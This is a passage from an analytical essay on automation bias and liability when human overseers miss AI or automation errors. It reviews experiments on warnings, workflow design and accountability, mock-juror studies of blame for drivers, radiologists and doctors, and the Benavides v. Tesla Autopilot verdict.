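Planting errors adds a lot of work when real errors are very rare. In Becker's first experiment, planted targets raised the share of images with a target from 10 to 25 percent. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 outputs and one is wrong. Her employer would have to plant about 330 errors to make a quarter of what she sees faulty, which would give her a third more to check. If that improved her chance of catching the real error by eight percentage points, she would have to check more than 4,000 planted errors for each additional real one she caught. The gain might be larger when errors start out so rare, but nobody has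 measured it. An airport may accept that much extra checking to find bombs, but few companies would do so to catch errors in refund claims.

### Warning people that the machine makes mistakes

A warning is easy to give, but people can believe it and still not check. Skitka, in *Automation*, had students monitor a simulated flight with an aid that announced events. She told them that the aid could fail but that their instruments were always accurate. They missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, while students without an aid missed 0.18 of the same six. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, they followed it about two-thirds of the time. Yet they underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing about 81 percent when it was 94 percent. Removing the aid would not have solved the problem, because students who had it handled more of the 100 events correctly overall.

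More recent experiments give mixed results. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, had people diagnose a fictional disease by judging whether a tissue sample contained more dark or light cells. An AI system gave advice on 60 samples and was wrong on 10, all with the same proportion of dark to light cells. Participants then classified more samples without the AI. The table gives the share of samples with that proportion that participants got wrong.

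| Experiment | What participants heard about the AI | Wrong with the AI on | Wrong after it was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 percent of its advice is wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | 80 percent of its advice is correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | AI systems can be biased and make errors | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | Same warning as in experiment 2 | 32% | 15% |
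| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | Warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

Describing the same accuracy as "20 percent wrong" seemed to work better than "80 percent correct", although the difference was not significant. The general warning nearly halved the errors in the second experiment. In the third, the same warning made almost no difference while the AI was on. It may have helped afterwards, when warned participants no longer did significantly worse than people who had never had the AI, but unwarned participants still did.

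In the last row, people who worked alone got only 4 percent of these samples wrong, so most of the errors in the other groups came from seeing the AI's answer. But the task was easy, and a hospital that buys software for difficult scans cannot simply turn it off.

### Forming a view before seeing the machine's

A less drastic change is to hide the machine's answer until the operator has recorded their own, a precaution Mayrhofer suggested for enterprises. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which both physicians and laypeople deferred more to an AI system when they saw its recommendation first. Explanations that appeared first had a particularly strong effect on the physicians.

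Another trial seems to support the opposite conclusion. Physicians who received the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 percent better on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who received it second, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*. Both groups did better than physicians who had only conventional resources.

The 8.9 percent advantage is compatible with the Columbia result. If an AI system is usually right, deferring to it raises a doctor's average score and makes the doctor less accurate only in the cases where the system is wrong. A hospital that compares workflows by average score could therefore choose the one in which its doctors catch the fewest AI errors.

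Training and explanations have not solved the problem either. Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines*, describes a trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers. Those whose AI gave flawed suggestions in three of six cases averaged 73.3 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for those who received accurate advice throughout. Since everyone took the course, the trial cannot show how much it helped. In an American study of 457 clinicians, biased AI predictions lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and showing clinicians which parts of the X-ray the model had used did little to reduce this loss. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, also consider watchfulness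 unreliable and suggest ways for designers to support it. But these trials show that a plausible design can fail too, so hospitals need to test it on cases where the machine is wrong.

### What punishment does to reporting

Accountability may also do harm that none of these experiments could detect. An organisation can fix a misleading screen only if it learns that the screen misled someone. After a near miss, often only the operator knows. If she could lose her job or licence for reporting it, she is safer keeping quiet, and the fault then stays in place for the next operator.

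A Danish law passed in 2001 gave air traffic controllers confidentiality and protection from punishment for most mistakes they reported, and made it an offence not to report. Controllers filed about 15 reports in the year before the new system and nearly 1,000 in its first year. These figures don't separate the effect of the protection from that of the new duty to report, and they count reports, not accidents prevented. Still, controllers had evidently left many mistakes unreported before the law. Denmark also continued to hold controllers accountable, but for reporting their mistakes instead of for making them.

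Safety specialists call this sort of compromise a *just culture*. In the version that David Marx, an engineer and lawyer, wrote for American hospitals in 2001, managers console someone who made an honest error, coach someone who took a risk they did not recognise or believed was justified, and punish someone who consciously disregarded a serious risk. The response does not depend on what happened to the patient. A radiologist who studies a scan and misses a tumour has made an error. A reviewer who approves files at a glance because the whole team does has taken a risk. A safety driver who watches television in a moving test car is probably reckless.

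The conviction of RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, shows how far the criminal law can depart from this scheme. In December 2017 she tried to get Versed, a sedative, from an electronic medicine cabinet for Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient who was anxious about a scan. Vaught typed "VE" but did not find the drug, because the cabinet listed it under its generic name, midazolam. She used an override that gave her access to more drugs, searched again, and took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing. Murphey died. Vaught admitted her mistake to the hospital. The hospital should have reported it to regulators but did not, and it reached a settlement with the family. In March 2022 a jury acquitted Vaught of reckless homicide but convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. The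 judge sentenced her to three years of probation.

The cabinet made no error, so this was not strictly a missed error, but the case is a good test of just culture because Vaught had reported herself. Prosecutors stressed the signs she had overlooked. The vial's cap warned of a paralysing agent, and vecuronium is a powder that has to be mixed, while Versed is a liquid. Her defence replied that nurses at the hospital routinely used overrides. Under Marx's scheme, choosing the wrong name was an error, and the override was at most a risk that her managers tolerated. Failing to read the label is harder to classify. Marx would punish only recklessness, but the court punished Vaught even though the jury decided that she had not been reckless.

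The American Nurses Association warned that the verdict would discourage honest reporting. This prediction is plausible, but counting reports would not be enough to test it, because a fall could mean that nurses were hiding errors or making fewer. To tell which, a hospital would need an independent count of errors, such as from audits of patient records, before and after the verdict.

The cabinet could also be changed. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American non-profit organisation, recommends requiring nurses to type at least five letters of a drug's name before a cabinet offers any drugs during an override, which is enough to separate Versed from vecuronium. Unlike the conviction, this rule protects patients even if nurses remain as distracted as before.

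The reporting argument is weaker where the evidence survives without the operator's help. Uber's car recorded the Tempe crash to a fraction of a second, and opposing lawyers can find an invented citation whether or not its author admits to it. But a log may show that a reviewer approved a file without showing why the error looked right to her. The argument also does not justify promising never to punish anyone, because a reviewer could then approve everything unread and report each miss without consequence.

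### Size, durability and cost

None of these experiments compared a serious threat of blame with a redesigned workflow on the same task. Kupfer and colleagues came closest. In their study, informing participants about system errors increased checking, while reminding them of their responsibility did not, but both interventions were only instructions. Laboratories cannot threaten volunteers with prosecution or the loss of a career, so the strongest form of accountability and its side effects remain untested.

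The measured effects are therefore hard to rank. Planted errors reduced misses by somewhat more than a quarter when they resembled real ones, and the effect of warnings ranged from nearly halving errors to almost nothing. Accountability helped students but made no significant difference to pilots. Pilots are much more like the operators whom courts and employers blame than students are, so these results are a poor basis for claiming that more blame would make those operators safer.

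Less is known about how long these effects last. Wilkins notes that most accountability experiments are short and that nobody knows how quickly the effect fades. Vicente and Matute's online experiments took about 14 minutes, so they don't show whether a warning still affects a radiologist a year after reading it. Planted errors have an advantage because the employer keeps adding them. A physical or software barrier can last even longer, unless people routinely bypass it, as nurses did with the override.

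Accountability looks like an easy option for an organisation because the operator bears most of the burden. The drawbacks for the organisation appear later, as false alarms and unreported problems. Planted errors and independent first opinions take working time from the start, and a manager who bought a machine to save that time may resist them. The five-letter rule adds a few keystrokes to a nurse's work and some delay in an emergency.

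The threat of blame could also be aimed at managers. It can only change what a person controls, and an operator controls little beyond her own effort and her willingness to raise an alarm. A manager can slow the pace, plant test cases or change the screen. If accountability works at all, it should prevent more misses when it falls on the people who set the workflow. Economic models of liability include the same assumption, since a liable company in these models can invest in accuracy. The experiments, however, tested accountability only on the people doing the checking.

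## How jurors, the public and operators themselves assign blame

Dividing blame according to how much control each party had only works if jurors, employers and the public can judge that control. Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone implies that they often misjudge it and blame the operator too much. Researchers test this by randomly giving people different versions of a short written case, changing one detail at a time, and comparing their answers.

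In some of these stories, an operator misses a machine's error, while in others the operator wrongly overrules a machine that was right. People react differently to the two, so it matters which one an experiment tested.

### Cars with a human and a machine driver

In May 2016 a man died when his Tesla, running on Autopilot, failed to brake for a tractor-trailer. Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the trailer. A rumour spread that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film, but there turned out to be no evidence for it. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) examines whether people generally focus on the human in such cases.

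In September 2017, researchers gave 786 Americans a story about a car with a main driver and a backup, whose job was to correct the main driver's mistakes. Either could be a person or a machine. The main driver stayed on course towards a pedestrian, the backup did nothing, and the pedestrian died. Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how blameworthy each driver was and how much each had caused the death. The two ratings hardly differed, so the researchers averaged them.

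| Main driver | Backup | Rating of main driver | Rating of backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 74 | 74 |
| Person | Machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine | Person | 57 | 73 |
| Machine | Machine | 68 | 69 |

The third row covers a missed machine error. The human backup scored 73 for blame, almost the same as a person backing up another person, so participants did not blame the backup more when the main driver was a machine. They blamed the machine less when a person was supposed to be watching it (57 compared with 68), but they did not shift that blame to anyone else.

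A second experiment with 779 people gave similar results. The human backup scored 70 for blame, and the machine, or the company that made it, scored about 60. A person driving an ordinary car alone scored 76, only slightly more than the backup, who only had to watch. Participants gave 33 points to the occupant of a fully autonomous car, who had no part in the driving. But they also gave 36 to an ordinary car or its maker when the driver was at fault, so some of them may have avoided very low scores.

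The company's precaution of providing a human backup does not easily justify the machine's lower rating, because participants did not give human main drivers the same credit for having a backup. They also rated the human and the machine as equally competent, so low expectations of the machine do not explain the difference. When only one of the two drivers made a mistake, participants blamed that driver about equally whether it was a person or a machine. The difference also disappeared in a third experiment, in which the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five.

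These experiments are good evidence that people put little blame on the machine when a human shares control, but weaker evidence that 73 is too much blame for the human, because participants did not learn how hard it would have been to intervene. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) also points out that the story described a driver who "decided to not intervene", rather than one who missed the error.

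### Drivers who could hardly react

Beckers and colleagues ran an experiment that varied the driver's ability to react. They analysed answers from 238 licensed drivers, who read about a driver called Robyn. Robyn's car had driven itself without trouble for a long time. It then reached a situation it could not handle and signalled Robyn to take over immediately. Robyn failed to do so, and the car crashed. In one version, Robyn had been paying full attention. In the others, Robyn had been looking for a podcast, thinking about dinner, reading news articles or daydreaming about a holiday.

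Participants understood that a distracted driver is less aware of the road and less able to take over, but they still held Robyn mainly responsible. On a 100-point responsibility scale, the researchers' statistical model put the manufacturer about 56 points below Robyn and the car about 65 points below. Participants' ratings of Robyn's ability to react had no significant effect on how responsible they held Robyn, and the model's margin of error allows for only a small effect. If one participant rated Robyn's ability 50 points higher than another did, the model would predict a responsibility rating between about 4 points lower and 12 points higher. If blame tracked ability exactly, the rating would be 50 points higher.

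Beckers and colleagues argue that blame should not exceed a driver's ability to control the outcome. This argument is too simple for the versions in which Robyn chose to read or search for a podcast, because Robyn caused the loss of that ability and people can blame Robyn for the choice, as they blame a drunk driver for drinking. The versions in which Robyn's mind wandered test the argument better, because long periods of supervision make minds wander whether or not the driver wants them to. Participants blamed Robyn about as much in those versions as in the ones where Robyn chose the distraction.

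The attentive version is the closest to a case where an operator misses an error despite paying attention. Participants blamed the attentive Robyn less than the distracted one, but the researchers found no sign that they blamed the car or its manufacturer more. The comparison is imperfect because the car signalled that it needed help, whereas an operator who misses an error usually gets no warning.

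Many participants explained that Robyn had chosen to use the car and accepted the duty to supervise it, and some cited the owner's manual. The few who mentioned that people are easily distracted or slow to react held Robyn less responsible. Of the 250 people recruited, 201 had never or rarely driven a partially automated car. The question was also ambiguous. It asked how far each party was "responsible for the accident", and someone who answered "totally" for Robyn may have meant only that watching the road was Robyn's duty.

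### Fumble bias

In *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, Avery uses the term *fumble bias* for a tendency to put most of the fault on a person a machine has handed control to, even when that person was badly placed to succeed. He asked 30 Americans eligible for jury service to read 16 crash reports. In each, some time before the crash, the AI driving the car told the human to take over. Participants rated who was at fault on a scale from 0 ("definitely the human driver") to 100 ("definitely the AI").

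The average was 12.5, which is 2.5 standard deviations from the midpoint. Statisticians usually call 0.8 standard deviations a large effect. When Avery replaced "the AI" with its developers or the company that created it, in two more groups of 30, the averages were still 12.5 and 15.4. This suggests that people did not spare the AI only because it makes no sense to blame a machine.

He also gave 35 people one report each and asked who was at fault, who deserved the blame, who was the legal "proximate cause" and who should be legally liable. The answers did not differ significantly, but 35 people are too few to be confident that jurors generally treat these questions as one. If they do, a judge who carefully explains the difference between causing a harm and being liable for it may not change the verdict much.

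Not all of this is bias. In some of Avery's reports, the human had been driving for half an hour or more before the crash, and it is sensible to blame a driver for what happens then. In others the crash came within moments of the handover, yet the average stayed below 28 for every report. The scale also forced participants to take fault away from one party to give it to the other, so they could not say both were fully to blame.

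Avery's second scenario is closer to a missed machine error. An AI system recommends bail of $40,000 for a Black defendant, when about $5,000 is more usual. The judge has a duty to review the recommendation, but sets bail at $40,000. The man cannot pay and spends a long time in jail before the charges are dismissed, and researchers later suspect racial bias. Half of the 130 participants read this version, and the other half read one with a human expert instead of the AI.

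On a similar scale, where a lower number means more fault for the judge, the average was 37.6 with the AI and 46.8 with the human expert, a moderate difference of 0.41 standard deviations. This is better evidence of bias than the much larger effect in the car experiment, because the judge acted identically in both versions. Participants thought the AI had far less moral capacity than the expert, and Avery found a correlation between the moral capacity they saw in a party and the fault they assigned to it. People may therefore excuse the machine because they see it as incapable of moral wrongdoing, without considering who built or bought it.

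Avery then tested a remedy on 80 people. Half of them also read that research shows handovers put the recipient at a disadvantage. Their average was 49.4, almost equal fault, compared with 38.3 for the others. The result is encouraging for lawyers who defend operators, but the added text stated clearly that handovers set people up for failure, and in a trial the company could call its own expert to dispute that.

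### Radiologists before mock jurors

In experiments about radiologists, participants answer a question closer to the one a real jury decides. *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (Cheng and Shroff, 2025) describes a study in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues presented 1,334 American adults with invented malpractice suits. The radiologist had missed a brain bleed in one suit and lung cancer in the other. Participants answered yes or no to whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table shows the share in the brain bleed case who answered no, siding with the patient.

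| What the AI did | What participants learned about its errors | Sided against the radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| There was no AI | – | 56% |
| Missed the bleed too | Nothing | 50% |
| Missed the bleed too | 1 percent of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34% |
| Found the bleed | Nothing | 73% |

The two middle rows show cases where the radiologist missed the AI's error. Participants were no harder on a radiologist who missed the bleed along with the AI than on one who had no AI, since the difference between 50 and 56 percent could easily be chance. The lung case gave the same result (about 64 and 65 percent). Participants assigned extra blame when the AI had found the problem and the radiologist had not, which Bernstein calls an "AI penalty".

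Telling participants the AI's error rate helped the radiologist considerably. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein suggests that people tend to think AI is magic, and feel more sympathy for a radiologist who contradicts it once they know it makes mistakes. That explanation fits another version, in which the AI found the bleed but half of its alarms were false. It fits less well when the radiologist missed the AI's error, because that AI was wrong about only one in a hundred of the scans it cleared. Participants may instead have thought it reasonable to trust such a reliable AI, or concluded that the bleed must have been hard to see.

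In the face-matching experiments, people who believed a system was very accurate corrected fewer of its errors. Jurors who learn that a system is very accurate may also be more willing to forgive the operator for missing an error.

Bernstein's team published another experiment in Nature Health in March 2026, again using the brain case. The AI correctly flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding, and the patient suffered permanent brain damage. According to *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 106 of 142 participants (75 percent) sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. When the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the result, 74 of 140 did (53 percent).

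The AI was right in both versions of this experiment, so the mistake was the radiologist's, not the machine's. The experiment still shows that a change to the workflow can protect the operator in court without helping the patient. The second radiologist read the scan twice, saw the same warning, and was still wrong. Participants seem to have given credit for effort or for an independent opinion. The experiment can't separate the two, because only the radiologist who read the scan twice formed a view before seeing the AI's.

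In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says the AI penalty also gives radiologists an incentive not to disagree with AI, because a disagreement will count against them if they turn out to be wrong. Patients then undergo more follow-up tests, and everyone pays for them.

### Doctors who follow or reject advice

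Similar experiments have tested how people judge doctors who choose a treatment. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) described a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an AI system to recommend a chemotherapy dose. The system recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg or an unusual one of 4,500 mg, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

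A doctor who accepted the advice and harmed the patient had missed a machine error, while one who rejected it had overruled a machine that was right. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with new samples from the United States and Germany. It included German doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, while lay jurors decide such cases in the United States. The table gives the average ratings, and higher numbers mean the decision was rated more reasonable.

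| AI's advice and doctor's decision | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted (AI wrong) | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Unusual dose, accepted (AI wrong) | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected (AI right) | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard dose, rejected (AI right) | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Number of people analysed | 1,356 | 1,202 | 1,358 | 248 |

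All four groups thought it more reasonable to accept a standard recommendation than to reject it. When an AI system recommended five times the standard dose, Americans in 2020 rated a doctor who followed the advice and harmed the patient slightly higher than one who gave the standard dose instead. In the later samples, participants judged accepting and rejecting the unusual dose about equally reasonable.

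Tacconelli and colleagues describe the American result as a successful replication, and the pattern is the same, but the main effect was much smaller. Rejecting correct standard advice lowered the doctor's score by 1.9 points in 2020 and by 0.7 three years later. The two studies worded the question slightly differently, so the difference does not prove that attitudes changed, but it is a reason not to rely on the exact size of either effect. German doctors were more lenient than the public overall, but they came from four university hospitals and may not judge as court-appointed experts would.

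People are thus fairly forgiving of a doctor who follows wrong advice but quite hard on a driver whose car fails. This may be because the medical experiments asked only about the doctor, while the car experiments asked people to compare the driver with the machine or its maker. It may also be because the doctor uses the machine as an adviser, whereas the driver is there to watch it. Accepting a standard dose also looks like ordinary good practice, and failing to brake does not. No experiment has varied these factors within one scenario, so neither set of experiments is a safe basis for predicting how jurors would treat a code reviewer.

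The pattern of blame in the medical results gives operators a bad incentive. In the brain case, 73 percent sided against the radiologist who contradicted an AI that was right, but only 50 percent sided against the one who agreed with an AI that was wrong. A radiologist who wants to avoid losing a lawsuit should therefore lean towards agreeing with the machine, even if she is employed to catch its mistakes. Fear of blame, if it affects her at all, may increase automation bias.

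### How operators judge themselves

The drone experiment in *Don't blame me* measured how responsible operators felt. Each of 274 people watched ten flights in which a delivery drone got into difficulty, and had seven seconds to choose what it should do. Some participants could choose from all six possible actions, while for others an AI system had blocked all but four, two or one as unsafe. In the last flight, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated how much they agreed that they were responsible for the crash.

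People who had only one action available felt much less responsible than those who had two, four or six, who did not differ significantly from one another. The effect was large, and the number of options accounted for roughly a third of the variation in participants' ranked answers. Ratings of the AI's developer did not change. As in the experiments by Awad and colleagues, when people held one party less responsible, they did not hold another more responsible.

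None of the participants could have prevented the last crash, but those with several options felt more responsible because they believed they had a real choice. Guilt after an accident is therefore poor evidence that an operator had control. A company could probably make its operators feel responsible by giving them a second button, even if the button would not help in an emergency. However, the participants were beginners in a simulation, and professionals who know the system well might be harder to mislead.

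### Workers who blame management

Some people blame the organisation first. *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?* (Tilo, 2026) reports a September 2026 survey of 514 American workers in manufacturing, construction, logistics and similar jobs, who read about a workplace safety procedure that contained a mistake. When the procedure was drafted by an AI system and never reviewed, and someone was seriously injured, 28 percent blamed the company's leaders and 28 percent blamed its safety department. Only 9 percent blamed the employee who handled the document.

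This is a counterexample to the idea that people always blame whoever is closest to the accident, but no one had the task of catching that mistake, so no supervisor had missed it. In the version closest to a missed machine error, someone had reviewed the AI's draft. The share who blamed leaders or the safety department then fell from 56 to 39 percent, which was also below the 49 percent for a procedure that a person had written. Tilo does not say whom the others blamed. The fall is consistent with the idea that a human check makes an organisation look less blameworthy, even when the check fails.

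The survey has other weaknesses. A safety department may be the reviewer, so blaming it does not always mean blaming management. The workers may also have sympathised with the employee. TRADESAFE, which ran the survey, sells workplace safety equipment, so it has an interest in showing that employers neglect safety.

### Hindsight

*Hindsight bias* is the tendency, after learning an outcome, to think it was easier to foresee than it was. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* credits Leonard Berlin with a well-known description of how this affects trials. When a lawyer points to an abnormality on an X-ray, even the jurors can see it, and they are then hard to persuade to excuse a radiologist who was "trained and paid for seeing the lesion".

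The jurors have a much easier task than the radiologist had, because they know that the scan contains a tumour and where it is. The radiologist had to search the whole image, one of many that day, most of which probably showed nothing. Running the substitution test as an experiment, with radiologists who know nothing of the lawsuit, would show the jurors whether to trust their impression that the tumour was obvious.

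Hindsight can distort judgments of designers too, but an operator's mistake is probably easier to show in court. A lawyer can give a jury one scan with an arrow on it, while showing that the hospital set too fast a pace requires months of records and an expert to interpret them.

The experiments on blame cannot measure hindsight bias, because the pedestrian dies or the patient suffers harm in every version and participants know this before they answer. Hindsight may therefore have raised all the ratings, including those for operators who did nothing unusual. To measure the effect, researchers would have to ask another group to judge the same conduct without telling them the outcome.

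### From ratings to verdicts

These studies are most useful for predicting what jurors will do, though they are imperfect even for that. Participants read a short text and answer alone, whereas real jurors hear experts from both sides and argue with each other, as the jury in *Benavides* did before it divided the fault between Tesla and the driver. Most malpractice suits settle before trial, but Tobia and colleagues note that the likely verdict still influences the settlement. A radiologist's lawyer therefore has good reason to present the AI's error rate and to mention an independent first reading.

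The experiments can also reveal bias, but only with an assumption about what should affect blame. Avery's bail result is good evidence of bias, because it is hard to see why a judge should deserve more blame for approving the same bad recommendation when it came from a machine. Whether Robyn's reduced ability should have lowered the blame depends on how Robyn lost it. The radiology results are even harder to interpret, because a juror who excuses the radiologist after learning the AI's error rate may be too impressed by the AI, or may have correctly understood that trusting it was reasonable.

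A majority also cannot settle who deserves the blame. If 73 percent of mock jurors blame a radiologist, her lawyer knows what to expect from a jury, but not whether a careful colleague would have seen the bleed or whether the hospital gave her enough time to look.

Awad and colleagues nevertheless expect juries to put too little pressure on the makers of partly automated cars, and suggest that national regulators set safety standards instead. This has a precedent in the United States, where carmakers largely escaped liability for injuries to occupants until the 1960s because people blamed the driver for the crash. Carmakers improved their designs only after new laws required it. The case for similar regulation in medicine is weaker so far, because the experiments with radiologists and doctors did not ask participants to judge the hospital or the company that made the AI.

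## How courts and statutes divide liability now

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami in *Benavides v. Tesla* found a driver 67 percent responsible for a fatal crash and Tesla 33 percent responsible. The driver had not been watching the road while using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. The judgment against Tesla still came to $243 million. According to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the verdict was the first by a federal jury on a fatal accident involving Autopilot.

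### A dropped phone on Card Sound Road

Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida set out the undisputed facts in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S along a two-lane country road in Key Largo, a few miles from his home. Autopilot was controlling the steering and speed. It is a "Level 2" system, which means the driver has to watch the road at all times and remains responsible for the driving.

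Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph while the car kept steering. About 66 seconds before the crash, the display showed a message that the cruise control would not brake. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car detected a stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it sounded no warning and did not brake. It ran through a T-junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. She died, and he suffered serious injuries.

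McGee told the emergency operator, "I wasn't looking." He later agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, and that reacting to the stop sign was his job, not the car's. Like the operator in Tempe, he had stopped watching the road, so the verdict is a poor guide to how a jury would treat a supervisor who was watching and still missed the error.

Like Uber, Tesla had evidence that its operator was not watching. In the three months McGee owned the car, the car recorded 23 "strikeouts", in which he lost the use of Autopilot for inattention. He often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and turned Autopilot back on. He had already had one strikeout on the drive that ended in the crash. Tesla did not retrain him or significantly restrict his use of the system.

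### Why the driver's fault did not clear Tesla

Angulo and Benavides's estate sued Tesla under product liability law, arguing that Autopilot's design was defective in three ways:

- Drivers could use it on unsuitable roads. The owner's manual told them to use the steering feature only on highways and limited-access roads, but the car let McGee switch it on anywhere. Tesla could have restricted it by location, which engineers call *geofencing*.
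- It checked whether drivers had their hands on the wheel, when a camera could have checked whether they were watching the road.
- Its automatic brakes responded only to hazards in the car's own lane, and the Tahoe was parked off the road.

Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* describes the first two as the major theories in the case.

Tesla (2025) argued in its post-trial motion that McGee was the sole cause of the crash and that no car could have prevented it in 2019. Its lawyers wrote that any safety feature may embolden a few reckless drivers while protecting many others, and that manufacturers will leave the feature out if they have to pay for the harm those few cause.

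Bloom had already rejected the claim that McGee must be the sole cause. In Florida, a defendant's conduct can be a legal cause of an injury without being the only or main cause, as long as it was a substantial factor. The plaintiffs' experts testified that the design had made McGee complacent, and McGee said he had thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes. But the experts conceded that he might have reached for his phone in any car, and that people without Autopilot run the same stop sign. Bloom held that the plaintiffs did not have to rule out that possibility with certainty, and left the question to the jury.

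Tesla's point about the cars of 2019 is strongest against the braking theory. The other two theories concern whether McGee would have been using Autopilot there at all and whether he would have been in the habit of looking away, so they do not require a car that could prevent the crash at the last second. Safeguards against both problems also existed by then. Since 2017 General Motors had sold a Cadillac that confined hands-free driving to mapped highways and monitored the driver with a camera.

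Still, such features were rare, and a Florida statute requires juries to judge a design by the state of the art when the maker built the product. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) relies on this rule in support of Tesla. It adds that brakes that respond to hazards outside the lane may also respond to hazards that aren't there and cause a rear-end collision. Uber gave the same reason for its one-second delay in Tempe.

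### How one third became $243 million

The jury valued the plaintiffs' losses at about $129 million, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. In Florida each wrongdoer generally pays only its own share, so Tesla owes 33 percent, or about $42.6 million. Of that, $23.1 million goes to Angulo and $19.5 million to the estate. McGee's share was the other $86 million, approximately. He settled with the plaintiffs before trial, so they keep what he agreed to pay and cannot collect the rest from Tesla.

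The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages. The percentages of fault don't limit these damages, because they are meant to punish and deter rather than compensate. Marquette's account mentions evidence of earlier crashes, Tesla's tendency to overstate what Autopilot could do, and suggestions that it had deleted data from the crash. Punitive damages make up more than four-fifths of the judgment, so most of it reflects the jury's view of how Tesla behaved rather than its share in causing this crash.

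Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict. She refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla has appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief on its side, as the Chamber of Commerce did. The arguments in the appeal would lead to very different bills for Tesla:

| Result | Compensation ($ million) | Punitive damages ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
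|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict stands | 42.6 | 200 | 242.6 |
| Punitive damages capped at three times compensation | 42.6 | 127.8 | 170.4 |
| Punitive damages no higher than compensation | 42.6 | 42.6 | 85.2 |
| No punitive damages | 42.6 | 0 | 42.6 |
| No punitive damages, and losses revalued at $69 million | 22.8 | 0 | 22.8 |
| Tesla not liable | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The punitive award looks like the part of the verdict most vulnerable on appeal. Florida law reserves punitive damages for reckless disregard of human life equivalent to manslaughter. Tesla cites *Tesla v. Banner*, a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeals court ruled out punitive damages on what Tesla calls a materially identical record. Even if the Eleventh Circuit throws out that award, the finding that Tesla was one-third responsible could survive.

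The trial also shows how much an argument about design depends on the designer's own records. Tesla denied to the plaintiffs that some of the crash data existed, but an independent researcher managed to retrieve it. Judge Bloom then imposed sanctions on the company in October 2025 over "willful" and "deliberate" violations, according to Electrek. Few injured people could pay a researcher to recover missing data.

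### The Riverside verdict and drivers who sue

In October 2023, Tesla won the first American trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, before a jury in Riverside County, California. Micah Lee's Model 3 had left a highway near Los Angeles in 2019, hit a palm tree and caught fire, killing him and seriously injuring two passengers. The plaintiffs said that Autopilot had steered the car off the road. Tesla argued that Lee had been drinking and that nobody could show Autopilot was on.

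The jurors who cleared Tesla deliberated for four days and split nine to three, so Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* overstates the result when it says they "had no trouble" reaching it. They also answered a narrower question than the Miami jury did, finding that the car had no *manufacturing defect*, meaning that nothing had gone wrong in making that particular car. Tesla won the same point in Florida, where Bloom dismissed the manufacturing claim because nobody had evidence that McGee's car differed from its intended design. The Miami plaintiffs won by proving a *design defect*, which affects every car of the model. The two verdicts are therefore compatible, and they do not show that jurors became more hostile to Tesla between 2023 and 2025.

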